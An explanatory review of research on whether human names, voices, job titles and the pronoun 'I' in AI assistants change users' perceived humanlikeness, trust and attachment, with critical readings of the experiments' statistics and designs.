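# How names, gender and pronouns for AI assistants affect trust and attachment

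## How could a name, a voice or a pronoun change how people treat software?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions or carries out tasks in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Most assistants have some features of a person. Amazon's Alexa has a woman's name and speaks aloud, and Anthropic's Claude has a human first name. Microsoft's Copilot is named after a job and OpenAI's ChatGPT after a technology, but both write "I" in their answers. Critics worry that such features lead people to trust a program more than its answers deserve, or to become emotionally dependent on it. Many designers add them to make software more pleasant and easier to use.

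A cue is a feature of a product, such as a name, voice or pronoun, that may lead people to see it as human-like. Anthropomorphism is a user's attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. Personification is the presentation of a product as if it were a person, by a designer, writer or speaker. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, make the same distinction and also separate design from description. A company can personify a product by giving it a voice, and a journalist can do so by writing that it "knows" things. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that robot researchers often use "anthropomorphism" both for how a machine looks and for what people read into it. When pooled studies then find a benefit, nobody can tell whether it came from the machine's appearance or from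 the qualities people attributed to it.

The maker controls most of the cues. A product team picks the name or job title, and a business that builds its own service on another company's model can choose a different one. Designers record or synthesise the voice and may label it with a gender; Apple lets people choose Siri's voice from a menu. Whether an assistant says "I" depends on its training text and its developer's instructions. With companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, the user often chooses the name and gender, as on Replika. But no company sets the pronoun a user applies to an assistant. Someone who calls Alexa "she" may see it as a person, or may just be using the pronoun that goes with a woman's name. Hearing "she" may then affect how other people treat the assistant.

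### Why such small things might matter

The oldest case is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world’s first chatbot* calls it the first chatbot. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock frame. It turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" by replacing the opening words and swapping the pronouns, so the program's "I" came from the user's "you". The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid.

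Weizenbaum reported that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He attributed the illusion to users, who assume that an odd reply has a purpose and supply the missing insight themselves. If they have to make too many strained excuses for the replies, the illusion may collapse. If he was right, a name or an "I" helps users form the illusion, but its effect should fade when the answers go wrong. His evidence is anecdotal, with no count of the people affected and no comparison group. It also doesn't show which cue mattered, because ELIZA had a woman's name (after the heroine of *Pygmalion*), a therapist's role and a first-person voice all at once. The name may have mattered least, since one of the scripted replies to the word "name" was "I am not interested in names".

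Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves studied this question in the laboratory at Stanford University. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, reported that even people experienced with computers judged them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise. The talk's title became the name of the theory. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that the human brain has not evolved fast enough to treat media differently from real people and places. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, described people as applying these rules mindlessly, without considering whether a computer merits them.

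The theory predicts that people will respond to a human name or a female voice in software as they habitually respond to a person with that name or voice, stereotypes included, even if they would deny that the program is anything like a person. Experience with computers should make no difference. Researchers who apply the theory to chatbots count names among the relevant cues. For example, *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* (2022) lists them alongside avatars and gestures.

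The theory gives less guidance on which cues matter most. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) class a human-sounding voice as a primary cue, along with a face, eye gaze, gesture and a human or animal shape. They propose that any one of these is enough to make a device feel like a social being. Wording, including self-reference, is a secondary cue that may help but is neither enough alone nor necessary. A name works by signalling an identity, such as a nationality. If they are right, giving an assistant a voice should make it feel more like a social being than having it write "I" would. They concede that the research so far does not support a full ranking of single cues.

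A 2023 repeat of the theory's most famous experiment did not find the original effect. In 1994, Nass and his colleagues had students take a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical one in another room. People tend to rate someone's work more kindly when that person asks them about it, and the students did the same for the computer. Those who answered on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, against 4.5 in the other room, with ten students in each group. The computer had no name or voice, and called itself "this computer" rather than "I". When Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people in the Netherlands for *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), both groups averaged 5.7.

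Heyselaar concludes that the effect belongs to new technology and wears off. She may be right, but her data fit equally well with an effect that never existed, since groups of ten can differ widely by chance. She also acknowledges that people today may assume all computers share their data, and so may have been polite in both rooms. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) still expects the theory to hold for chatbots, because they are new and have richer social cues than a desktop computer. Other researchers have revised the theory. In the version that *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes, people who use such systems for long enough develop separate habits for dealing with them. A human name would then matter less to an experienced user than to a new one, whereas Reeves and Nass expected experience to make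 no difference.

In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise some things and not others, and why some people do it more. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit. Epley explains in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* that people have only a human lens on the world, so eyes or a voice on an object can be enough to bring that knowledge to mind. The second is the need to explain and predict, which is stronger when a thing is uncertain or hard to interpret, as noted in *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026). The third is the desire for company.

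Names, voices and pronouns act mainly on the first of these. The other two depend on the situation and the user, so the theory predicts that the same name will have a larger effect when the assistant behaves unpredictably or the user is lonely. It also implies that a person with a strong enough need for company may see a companion in a program with no human name, and that changing the name would have little effect on that person.

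### What researchers measure

Whether any of this happens is a question about several different outcomes, which everyday talk of "trusting" or "bonding with" an assistant runs together.

| Term | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanlikeness | How human-like a user rates an assistant | A slider, or scales between paired words such as "machinelike" and "humanlike" |
| Cognitive trust | Confidence in its competence and reliability | Agreement with statements about accuracy and dependability |
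| Affective trust | Confidence that rests on felt warmth and goodwill | Agreement with statements about care, or about comfort in confiding |
| Reliance | Acting on its output, as opposed to saying that one trusts it | How often people follow its advice, or how far they move towards it |
| Overtrust | Trust or reliance greater than its actual reliability warrants | How often people accept answers that the researcher knows to be wrong |
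| Attachment | An emotional bond with it, whether or not the bond does harm | Questionnaires on closeness and on missing it |
| Emotional dependence | Feeling that one needs it and being distressed when it is unavailable | Questionnaires on need and distress, or reactions to losing access |

Stated trust is the easiest of these to collect. Inie and colleagues, for example, showed people short pitches for two fictitious products and asked which they would be more likely to trust for their own use. A question like that can capture a preference, but nobody can rely on a product that does not exist. To measure reliance, a researcher needs a task. In a common design, a person estimates some quantity, sees the assistant's figure and then gives a final estimate. The weight of the advice is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

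weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, sees the assistant suggest 140 and settles on 130 has given its advice a weight of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. That weight is sensible if the assistant is usually right and overtrust if it is usually wrong, so a high trust score alone doesn't show overtrust.

Questionnaires on humanlikeness also have faults. The Godspeed questionnaire, widely used for robots, has 24 items on five qualities. Phillips and de Visser point out that its anthropomorphism part mixes how human the robot looks with what people attribute to it. They also list the Anthropomorphic Response measure, which counts trust, empathy and satisfaction as parts of anthropomorphism. A researcher who used its total score to show that anthropomorphism goes with trust would partly be correlating trust with itself. Other questionnaires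 measure a lasting trait. The 30-item Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire measures how far a person attributes emotions, intentions and the like to technology, nature and animals in general, so it can identify people prone to anthropomorphism but can't measure the effect of a particular name.

Attachment and dependence should also be distinguished. Many people thank a voice assistant, and some grow fond of one, without being upset by an outage. *The Re-Enchanting Machine* (2026) treats dependency as different in kind from harmless anthropomorphism, though one can turn into the other for some users, especially lonely or otherwise vulnerable ones. Hours of use are a poor measure of either attachment or dependence, since a programmer may spend all day with an assistant and feel nothing for it.

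### From cue to behaviour

The case against human-like assistants usually assumes that a cue such as a name, voice or pronoun makes software seem more human, which raises trust or attachment, which in turn changes behaviour. The user might act on a wrong answer, for example, or talk to the chatbot every night instead of ringing a friend. Phillips and de Visser give a similar account of robots, with anthropomorphism as the likely step between a design feature and people's response to it. They add that the robot's later behaviour can strengthen or undo the first impression. Nass and Reeves's theory allows that a cue can change behaviour directly, even when the user would say the program is not human-like at all.

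Much of the evidence for the chain concerns its later links. A survey may find that people who rate an assistant as more human-like also trust it more, but this doesn't show that a human name would raise either rating. Such correlations could arise even if the name had no effect. Good answers could make an assistant seem both more human and more trustworthy, loneliness could increase both perceived humanlikeness and attachment, or people might first come to trust the assistant and only then begin to see it as someone.

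An experiment gets round this by leaving the cue to chance. Suppose a bank randomly gives 200 customers one of two help assistants. Half get "Emma", who speaks in a woman's voice and says "I"; the other half get "Service Assistant", which answers in text and never says "I". On a seven-point trust scale Emma averages 4.9 and Service Assistant 4.5, and within each group the scores have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around the average) of 1.0. The standardised effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

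*d* = (4.9 − 4.5) ÷ 1.0 = 0.4

Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that the average Emma customer is more trusting than about 66 per cent of the Service Assistant customers. The groups still overlap a great deal, so a randomly chosen Emma customer will be more trusting than a randomly chosen Service Assistant customer about 61 times in 100.

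The 1994 politeness result works out to an effect size (*d*) of about 1.6, which is very large, while Heyselaar found −0.03. With her group sizes, the margin of error is roughly a third of a standard deviation either way, so her result is hard to reconcile with an effect close to the original but compatible with a small one.

The bank's experiment does not show that a woman's name builds trust, because it changed the name, the voice, the pronoun and the medium together. In a bundled manipulation like this, any one of the four changes could have produced the whole difference, or two could have had opposite effects. Such bundles are common. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) compares whole packages of cues, as its title makes clear, which is reasonable for a company choosing between two finished designs. To learn what the name does, the bank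 would have to change only the name, or test the cues in every combination.

Suppose the bank changes only the name, and both groups average 4.5 on trust and give the same average rating for humanlikeness. Within each group, customers who find the assistant more human-like may still trust it more. That correlation would be real, but renaming the assistant would still not raise trust. Even when a name does raise both ratings, the link between them is still a correlation, because the bank randomly assigned the names but not how human-like each customer found the assistant.

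Effects also tend to shrink at each step of a causal chain. If a name raises perceived humanlikeness by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of humanlikeness raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations, then the name raises trust by 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) through this route. Heyselaar planned for 64 people per group, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5. The same chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 requires nearly 2,000 people per group, and an effect on behaviour, one step further along, would probably be smaller still. If an experiment with 64 people per group finds that a name made an assistant seem more human but finds "no effect" on behaviour, the second result is only weak evidence that the name didn't change behaviour.

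## Does a human name make people trust an assistant more?

A human name alone seems to have little effect on trust. When researchers changed a financial chatbot's name separately from its picture and writing style, they found no effect on trust, or even on how human-like it seemed. One smaller experiment suggests that a name does have an effect. Most of the remaining evidence comes from studies that changed the name along with something else, as in the comparison of Emma with Service Assistant at the imaginary bank.

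### A self-driving car called Iris

In *The mind in the machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars in a driving simulator. The first was an ordinary car. The second could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third was the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female and played recordings of a human voice reading almost the same script.

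After driving for about six minutes, people answered questions about the car. During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash the researchers had made almost impossible to avoid. The researchers recorded each driver's heart rate and had 42 students judge from video how startled the driver looked. They reasoned that someone who trusts a car will stay calmer when something goes wrong.

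Iris's drivers attributed more of a mind to their car than drivers of the nameless self-driving car did (*d* = 0.65). They were also calmer in the crash (*d* = 0.68) and blamed the car less for it (*d* = 0.44). Iris scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on a measure of overall trust, which combined the questionnaire with the two crash measures. On the questionnaire alone, Iris scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .14, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 14 times in 100). Groups of about 33 people are too small to confirm or rule out an effect of that size.

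The evidence that Iris, the named car, increased trust depends heavily on how calm its drivers were during the crash, and calmness is a doubtful measure of trust. A friendly voice may soothe people whatever they think of the car's driving. There is some reason to suspect this, because drivers of the nameless car said they trusted it far more than the ordinary car's drivers trusted theirs (*d* = 0.98), yet they were no calmer during the crash.

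Waytz and colleagues also concluded that the cars affected trust by changing how much of a mind people saw in them. But their questions about the car's mind included how smart it was and how well it could plan a route. People who think a car is good at those things will tend to trust it to drive, so the questions themselves created part of the link between seeing a mind in the car and trusting it. The analysis also treated the three cars as steps on a single scale, so some of the result came from the contrast with an ordinary car, which could not drive itself.

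Even if people did trust Iris more, the name may have had no effect, because name, gender and voice all changed together. If Lombard and Xu are right that a human-sounding voice is enough to make a device feel like a social being, people might have trusted a talking car called "Vehicle 7" just as much.

### "David" and "bot#156"

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) separated the effect of the name from that of the other cues. They had 1,256 people, more than 90% of them in the United States, ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser was named either "David" or "bot#156", and its picture showed either a person or a computer. It wrote either in a friendly style with small talk or in a detached, procedural one. The styles also differed in details such as how long the adviser appeared to think before replying. The researchers randomly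 assigned each person to one of the eight combinations of name, picture and style, so about half the participants met each name.

Afterwards people rated the adviser on four questions about humanlikeness from the Godspeed questionnaire, using a seven-point scale.

| Cue | Average with the human version | Average with the machine version | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 3.996 | 3.706 | 0.290 | .005 |
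| Picture | 3.953 | 3.749 | 0.204 | .050 |
| Name | 3.859 | 3.852 | 0.007 | .934 |

With over 600 people per name, the margin of error is about 0.18 points either way. The true effect of "David" on perceived humanlikeness is therefore unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points, or an eighth of a standard deviation. Writing style had a larger effect, but it was still small (*d* = 0.18).

A name might still help when the rest of the design matches it. The adviser with all three human cues scored 0.57 points higher than the one with none, which is more than we'd expect from the three separate differences in the table. But the adviser that had David's name and a human photo but wrote like a machine scored 0.65 points lower than the one with all three cues, slightly below the one with none.

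No cue or combination of cues had a statistically significant effect on cognitive or affective trust. But people who found the adviser more human-like tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

### Why both results can be true

The two results are consistent if the correlation comes from differences between people, as it could among the imaginary bank's customers. The eight designs accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the variation in perceived humanlikeness, and nearly all the rest was between people who had met the same adviser. Someone who enjoys chatting with software may find either version more human-like and more trustworthy than a sceptic would.

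Some people may also tend to give higher ratings on every question. In this experiment, people who said they knew more about finance also rated the adviser as more human-like (a correlation of 0.26) and reported more affective trust (0.33), though there is no obvious reason why financial knowledge would make a chatbot seem more human.

The lack of a detected effect on trust is more informative for some cues than for others. The friendly style raised humanlikeness by 0.18 standard deviations. If the whole correlation between humanlikeness and affective trust (0.59) were causal, that increase would raise affective trust by about 0.1 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.59). With 1,256 people, the study had slightly less than an even chance of detecting an effect that small, so its result is weak evidence that writing style has no effect on trust.

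The evidence on the name is much stronger. The name raised humanlikeness by only 0.005 standard deviations, so it could hardly have increased trust by making the program seem more human. Nass and Reeves's theory also allows a name to affect trust directly, but if "David" had raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment this large would have had more than a 90% chance of detecting it.

Reani and colleagues interpret their results differently, arguing that cues affect trust by changing how human the adviser seems. That could be true of writing style, but they did not show it, and they concede that their data can't establish cause and effect. Participants answered all the questions in the same session, after using the adviser.

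The same limit applies to the findings on risk. Participants rated how risky it would be to follow the adviser's recommendation. Those with more cognitive trust saw less risk. Affective trust, the feeling that an adviser is warm, was not linked to lower perceived risk, and in some analyses it went with slightly more.

The link between perceived humanlikeness and perceived risk depended partly on how much people said they knew about finance. Among those who said they knew little, each extra point of perceived humanlikeness was associated with 0.093 points less perceived risk through cognitive trust. Among those who said they knew a lot, the reduction through cognitive trust was 0.060 points, but a direct link of 0.161 points in the opposite direction outweighed it, so the more human the adviser seemed, the riskier they found its recommendation. Reani and colleagues suggest that these people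 may see an emotional tone as a sign of selling or sloppy reasoning.

If that is right, a human manner reassures the people least able to check the advice. But the effects are tiny on a seven-point scale, and the fullest model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. The direct link differed to a statistically significant degree between novices and more knowledgeable people in only some versions of the analysis. Self-rated knowledge may also partly measure confidence. Since the name did not make the adviser seem more human, these findings give no reason to expect the name "David" to mislead novices.

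### A robo-adviser called Alex

Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky got a different result with another adviser. Dolan (2026), in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*, reports that they asked 298 people, all in relationships, to imagine inheriting $10,000 and to choose between a riskier fund and a safer one. Either the person's romantic partner, an unnamed robo-adviser (a program that recommends investments), or a robo-adviser called "Alex" then advised them to switch to the other fund.

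People said they were as likely to follow Alex's advice as their partner's, and they trusted both significantly more than the nameless program. Affective trust accounted for more of the effect than cognitive trust. The effect is surprisingly large for one gender-neutral name, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that the name David made no difference.

| | "David" | "Alex" |
|---|---|---|
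| Size of the groups compared | About 630 | About 100 |
| What people did | Chatted with a simulated adviser, helped by suggested prompts | Imagined an inheritance and received advice to change funds |
| What the name replaced | "bot#156" | No name |
| What people reported | Humanlikeness, both kinds of trust, perceived risk | Likelihood of following the advice, both kinds of trust |
| Their own money at stake | No | No |

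The difference in task seems the most promising explanation. A name is a large part of what people know about a robo-adviser when they only imagine its advice, but people who have just chatted with one can judge it by its replies. If so, a name might affect how people respond to an advertisement or product page but stop mattering once they start using the product.

The effect of a human name may also depend on what it is compared with. "Bot#156" identifies one particular adviser, whereas "a robo-adviser" is only a type of product. If people respond to dealing with a particular adviser, whatever it is called, they would trust Alex more than an adviser with no name, but trust David and bot#156 equally. On the other hand, a serial number looks more mechanical than no name, which ought to have given David a larger advantage. An experiment comparing a human name, a code and no name would show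 which explanation is right.

The difference in outcomes explains less, because Hermann and Alberhasky measured both trust and willingness to follow advice, and the name raised both.

The result could also be due to chance. With about 100 people per group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations and will miss most smaller ones. When a small effect reaches significance in a sample of that size, it usually looks bigger than it is. Hermann told Dolan that the evidence of aversion to AI advice was robust across four experiments, but that refers to people's preference for their partners, and only one of the four experiments tested a name.

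The David result deserves more weight for assistants that people talk to, because the sample was much larger and people dealt with the adviser before judging it. Neither experiment tested names that users choose themselves, as many do with companion chatbots. The experiments also didn't compare good advice with bad, so they can't show whether a name causes overtrust. Hermann still warns designers against simply maximising trust, since people may come to rely too much on a flawed adviser.

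### Job titles and sales pitches

Many companies give a product a job title instead of a personal name, usually "assistant". In *When does the “assistant” heuristic work?*, Yanit (2025) tested whether this modest title attracts people. In one experiment, 307 people saw a screenshot of an AI called Nina, described as either a "task assistant" or a "task manager". In another, 300 people read about an AI "teaching assistant" or an AI "teacher". Both times, the higher-ranking title made people slightly more willing to use the product (*d* = 0.25) and raised perceived humanlikeness by almost half a point on a seven-point scale.

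The result reversed for credit scores. Yanit told 308 people about Orchid, an AI that suggests ways to improve a credit score, and called it either a "credit assistant" or a "credit analyst". Willingness to use it averaged 5.02 for the assistant and 4.63 for the analyst, and people also saw the analyst as less human-like. Yanit argues that people facing a critical task look for a helper, feel threatened by a machine that outranks them, and defend themselves by seeing it as less human.

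A single reversal is weak support for this theory. A separate group rated how critical each task was, and the average scores ranged only from 4.54 out of 7 for office tasks to 5.44 for credit. Yanit never tested the same pair of titles at different stakes, so the wording of the titles may have caused the reversal. A credit analyst, for example, is someone who might turn you down for a loan. All three differences in willingness were also barely significant, with *p*-values between .03 and .04.

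Yanit measured willingness to use a product, which can differ from trust, and nobody in these experiments used one. Still, a job title changed perceived humanlikeness when "David" did not. One possible reason is that people can infer what the product is supposed to do from "teacher" but not from a first name. Another is that Yanit's participants, like those who imagined advice from Alex, had little else to judge by.

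A company can also change how it describes a product without changing its name or title. Inie and colleagues tested this with eight pairs of fictitious products. In each pair, one description used human terms, such as a system that "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided them. The names stayed the same, including the two human ones, Cameron and Judy. Of the 954 people surveyed, about 640 chose which product in each pair they would trust more for their own use. They picked the one described in human terms in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51 per cent), which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

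The size of the preference varied by product. People chose each of the two personal assistants, Cameron and MonAI Maker, about 11 percentage points more often when it had the human-sounding pitch. The gap was similar for recommendation systems, but people showed no clear preference in most of the other pairs. With eight pairs, one or two may stand out by chance, although the preference for the human-sounding pitch for personal assistants appeared in both rounds of the survey.

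Human-sounding wording made little difference to how often people chose Judy, a legal adviser with a human name, over its rival, JurisDecide. People chose Judy 50 per cent of the time when they saw its plain pitch and 47 per cent when they saw its human-sounding one. Inie and colleagues report that people preferred the plain version of Judy but the human-sounding version of JurisDecide, which could suggest that human wording backfires on a product with a human name. Most of that pattern, however, comes from unequal group sizes, because 346 people saw the plain pitch for Judy and only 274 saw the human-sounding one.

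Many of the people who explained their choices had picked the product that could do less harm if it failed. One person preferred a system that recommended hobbies to one that dealt with finances, and another would sooner trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. The product's purpose seems to have mattered more to them than whether it was pitched as "knowing" things.

### The maker's name

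A personal name can also replace the name of a company. In *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces*, Ostrowski, Fu and colleagues (2022) had families try an Amazon Echo speaker, a Google Home speaker and Jibo, a small tabletop robot that turns towards whoever is speaking. Eleven families addressed the Echo as "Alexa". In a second study, another eleven addressed the same speaker, with the same abilities, as "Amazon", and the researchers also read out a short description of each device's maker.

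People rated the Echo lower on trust, competence and emotional engagement when it was called "Amazon" than when it was called "Alexa". Its rating as a companion and the number of times people used it did not change significantly. In MIT News' *Hey, Alexa! Are you trustworthy?*, Ostrowski says she had not expected such a big difference and attributes it to people's awareness that Amazon made the device.

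The comparison is weaker than it sounds. The researchers ran one study after the other instead of randomly assigning families to the two names. At least five of the eleven "Alexa" families already owned an Echo, compared with three people in the "Amazon" study, and owners may well think better of a device they chose to buy. The statistical test on trust treated 364 ratings as independent, although they came from about 60 people who had discussed the devices with their families, so the result looks more certain than it is. The researchers also introduced the company descriptions along with the new name, so the effect of the name alone is unknown.

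In a third study, by Ostrowski and colleagues, twelve families trusted a device that answered to "Alexa" more than one that answered to "Computer". The devices also differed in shape, and the researchers had added a rotating flag to the one called Alexa, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the name either.

Even so, the second study suggests that a personal name could affect trust without making a device seem more human. Families in that study trusted Google Home more than the Echo, although both devices now answered to their makers' names, probably because they thought better of Google than of Amazon. If so, people may trust "Alexa" partly because the name doesn't remind them of Amazon. Ostrowski told MIT News that a personified name could mislead users in this way, since the company it hides has access to their data.

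## Does it matter whether an assistant says "I"?

Like the name "Alexa", the word "I" can make people overlook the company behind an assistant. "I can't help with that" sounds like the assistant's own decision, although someone at the company probably made it. Some critics want chatbots to stop writing this way, and *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) lists first-person text among the features that make AI models seem human. But when researchers replaced "I" with "the system" in an experiment on more than 2,000 people, they found no effect on how human-like the assistant seemed or on its overall trustworthiness. They changed only one short phrase per answer, so using "I" throughout could still have a larger effect.

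### What can replace "I"

"I" presents the speaker as the one who knows, decides or recommends something. A designer who wants to avoid "I" can write "the system", use the passive voice or name the maker. Suppose a company called Larkfield runs an assistant. One user asks it to forge a job reference, and another asks whether two medicines are safe to take together.

| Form | Refusal | Advice | Who seems responsible |
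|---|---|---|---|
| First person | "I can't write a fake reference." | "I'd ask a pharmacist before taking these together." | The assistant |
| "The system" | "The system can't write a fake reference." | "The system recommends asking a pharmacist before taking these together." | A machine |
| Passive voice | "Fake references can't be provided." | "It is recommended that a pharmacist be consulted first." | Nobody |
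| The maker | "Larkfield doesn't let this assistant write fake references." | "Larkfield recommends asking a pharmacist before taking these together." | The company |

The refusal that names the maker is the most accurate, if Larkfield did set the rule. "Can't" in the other versions is misleading, because the model could probably write the letter but Larkfield has trained it not to. Naming the maker is less accurate for the advice, because the model generated that sentence and probably nobody at Larkfield checked it.

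Advice can also omit the speaker, as in "Ask a pharmacist before taking these together," but that is firmer than "I'd ask a pharmacist." Phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not sure" express doubt as well as referring to a speaker, so an experimenter who deletes them to remove the "I" also makes the assistant sound more certain.

Developers have considerable control over whether an assistant says "I". *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examined 42,500 passages generated by Pythia-410M, a small model trained only to continue text. An AI referred to itself in the first person in just 62 passages, while 29 per cent mentioned an AI in the third person, as in "the chatbot replied". An assistant's "I" therefore seems to come mostly from the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot. Newer models may differ, since Pythia's training text predates ChatGPT and the web now contains many chatbot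 replies.

Finished assistants say "I" very often. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted signs of personhood in replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and charted first-person pronouns separately because they far outnumbered the other signs.

### "Here's what I found"

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the effect of saying "I" on 2,165 adults in the United States. Each person clicked through 20 prewritten questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking, and got prewritten replies that looked like a chatbot's. Every reply opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and was otherwise identical. Half the participants only read the replies, while the others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The researchers randomly assigned about 540 people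 to each of the four combinations.

After each reply, people rated how accurate it was and how risky a mistake would be, and said whether they would check it against other sources. At the end, they rated the system's trustworthiness and answered five questions about how humanlike it seemed.

| Outcome | "I" instead of "the system" | Speech added to text |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanlikeness | No significant effect | Higher (*d* of about 0.17) |
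| Overall trustworthiness | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Accuracy of the replies | No overall effect; higher for medication, lower for careers | Higher |
| Risk if a reply were wrong | No overall effect; lower for medication, higher for careers | No significant effect |
| Willingness to check elsewhere | No overall effect | No overall effect |

The paper's abstract mentions the medication result but not the opposite one for careers, so someone who read only the abstract might conclude that "I" increases trust on a subject where mistakes are dangerous. The researchers tentatively suggest that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medicines but made its career information sound like opinion. They also recommend that designers consider alternatives to "I", but a result that reversed with the topic is weak support for that recommendation.

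Both effects were tiny. "I" raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 10 per cent for medication and lowered them by about 7 per cent for careers. The reported *p*-values for accuracy, all below .001, probably overstate how certain these effects are. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an estimate, is 0.0045 for the medication effect but about 0.02 for the matching health effect, even though everyone rated four replies on each topic. In the risk analysis, it is 0.02 for every topic, so the smaller figure is probably a mistake. With a standard error of 0.02, the *p*-value would be about .02 for the medication effect on accuracy and about .07 for the careers effect.

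The risk ratings are also hard to interpret because participants judged how risky it would be "if the system got this information wrong". Someone who thought a mistake quite likely might still give a low rating because it would do little harm, so a lower rating is not clear evidence of trust.

The evidence that humanlikeness was unaffected is stronger, at least for this change of wording. With over 1,000 people per version, the experiment had more than a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. But participants saw the same opening phrase 20 times and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have learned to skip it. The voice, by contrast, lasted for the whole reply. An assistant that writes "I'm sorry", "I think" and "I'd love to help" in one answer reminds users of a speaker far more often than this system did.

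As with the financial adviser named David, people who found the system more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, even though neither cue changed the trustworthiness rating. Here the two ratings partly measured the same thing, because one of the five humanlikeness questions was about the system's competence.

### Two papers, one experiment

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations, from Gen Z (aged 18 to 26) to Baby Boomers (58 to 77). "I" again had no effect on humanlikeness or trust, and speech again raised ratings of humanlikeness and accuracy.

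The 2026 paper reanalyses data from 1,485 of the original 2,165 participants, so its agreement with the earlier paper is not a replication, and the two published papers should count as one study of "I". *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an abstract on Google's research site that seems to describe an earlier version, gives the number as 1,530.

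The reanalysis gives little support to the medication result. It reports no effect of "I" on accuracy ratings for any topic. Its analysis of risk did not test whether the pronoun's effect varied by topic, so it could not have found the earlier pattern.

Participants' age group mattered more than either cue. Gen Z rated the system's humanlikeness 1.1 points below average on a scale that runs up to 25, while adding a voice raised the rating by only about half a point. Baby Boomers found the system more human-like than average but rated its replies as less accurate, so a generation that finds an assistant more human-like does not necessarily believe it more. The researchers found no sign that "I" worked better on one generation than another.

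### Changing more than the pronoun

Some experiments have found an effect when "I" was combined with other cues. Cohn and colleagues describe one by Seeger and Heinzl, in which a customer-service chatbot seemed more human-like and more trustworthy when it used "I" and "me". That version also paused before replying, while the other answered at once, so the pause could explain the difference.

Removing "I" from a reply may leave plenty of other human-like wording. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), 350 people in the United States read replies from chatbots and other language models, marked whatever seemed human-like and rewrote the text to make it less so. Two people judged each reply, and at least one of them saw a sense of self in 38 per cent of the replies, but feelings or opinions in 46 per cent, social skills in 42 per cent and an ability to think in 40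 per cent. Some readers even saw "Confidence: 100%" as a sign of a mind. The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers had asked people to look for such wording.

One of their examples is "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" Making it impersonal might require removing the pronoun, the show of empathy and the question about the user, which would leave nothing. The exercise shows what people notice when asked, but it did not test whether the rewritten replies changed anyone's trust. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's wording, only five tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism.

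A chatbot's warmth seems to matter more than its pronoun. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people and chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy (a grasp of what someone else thinks or feels) both affected ratings of humanlikeness, trust and closeness. The effects were stronger when the subject was personal, such as relationship advice. Competence affected trust but not humanlikeness, so designers may be able to increase trust in a chatbot without making it seem more human.

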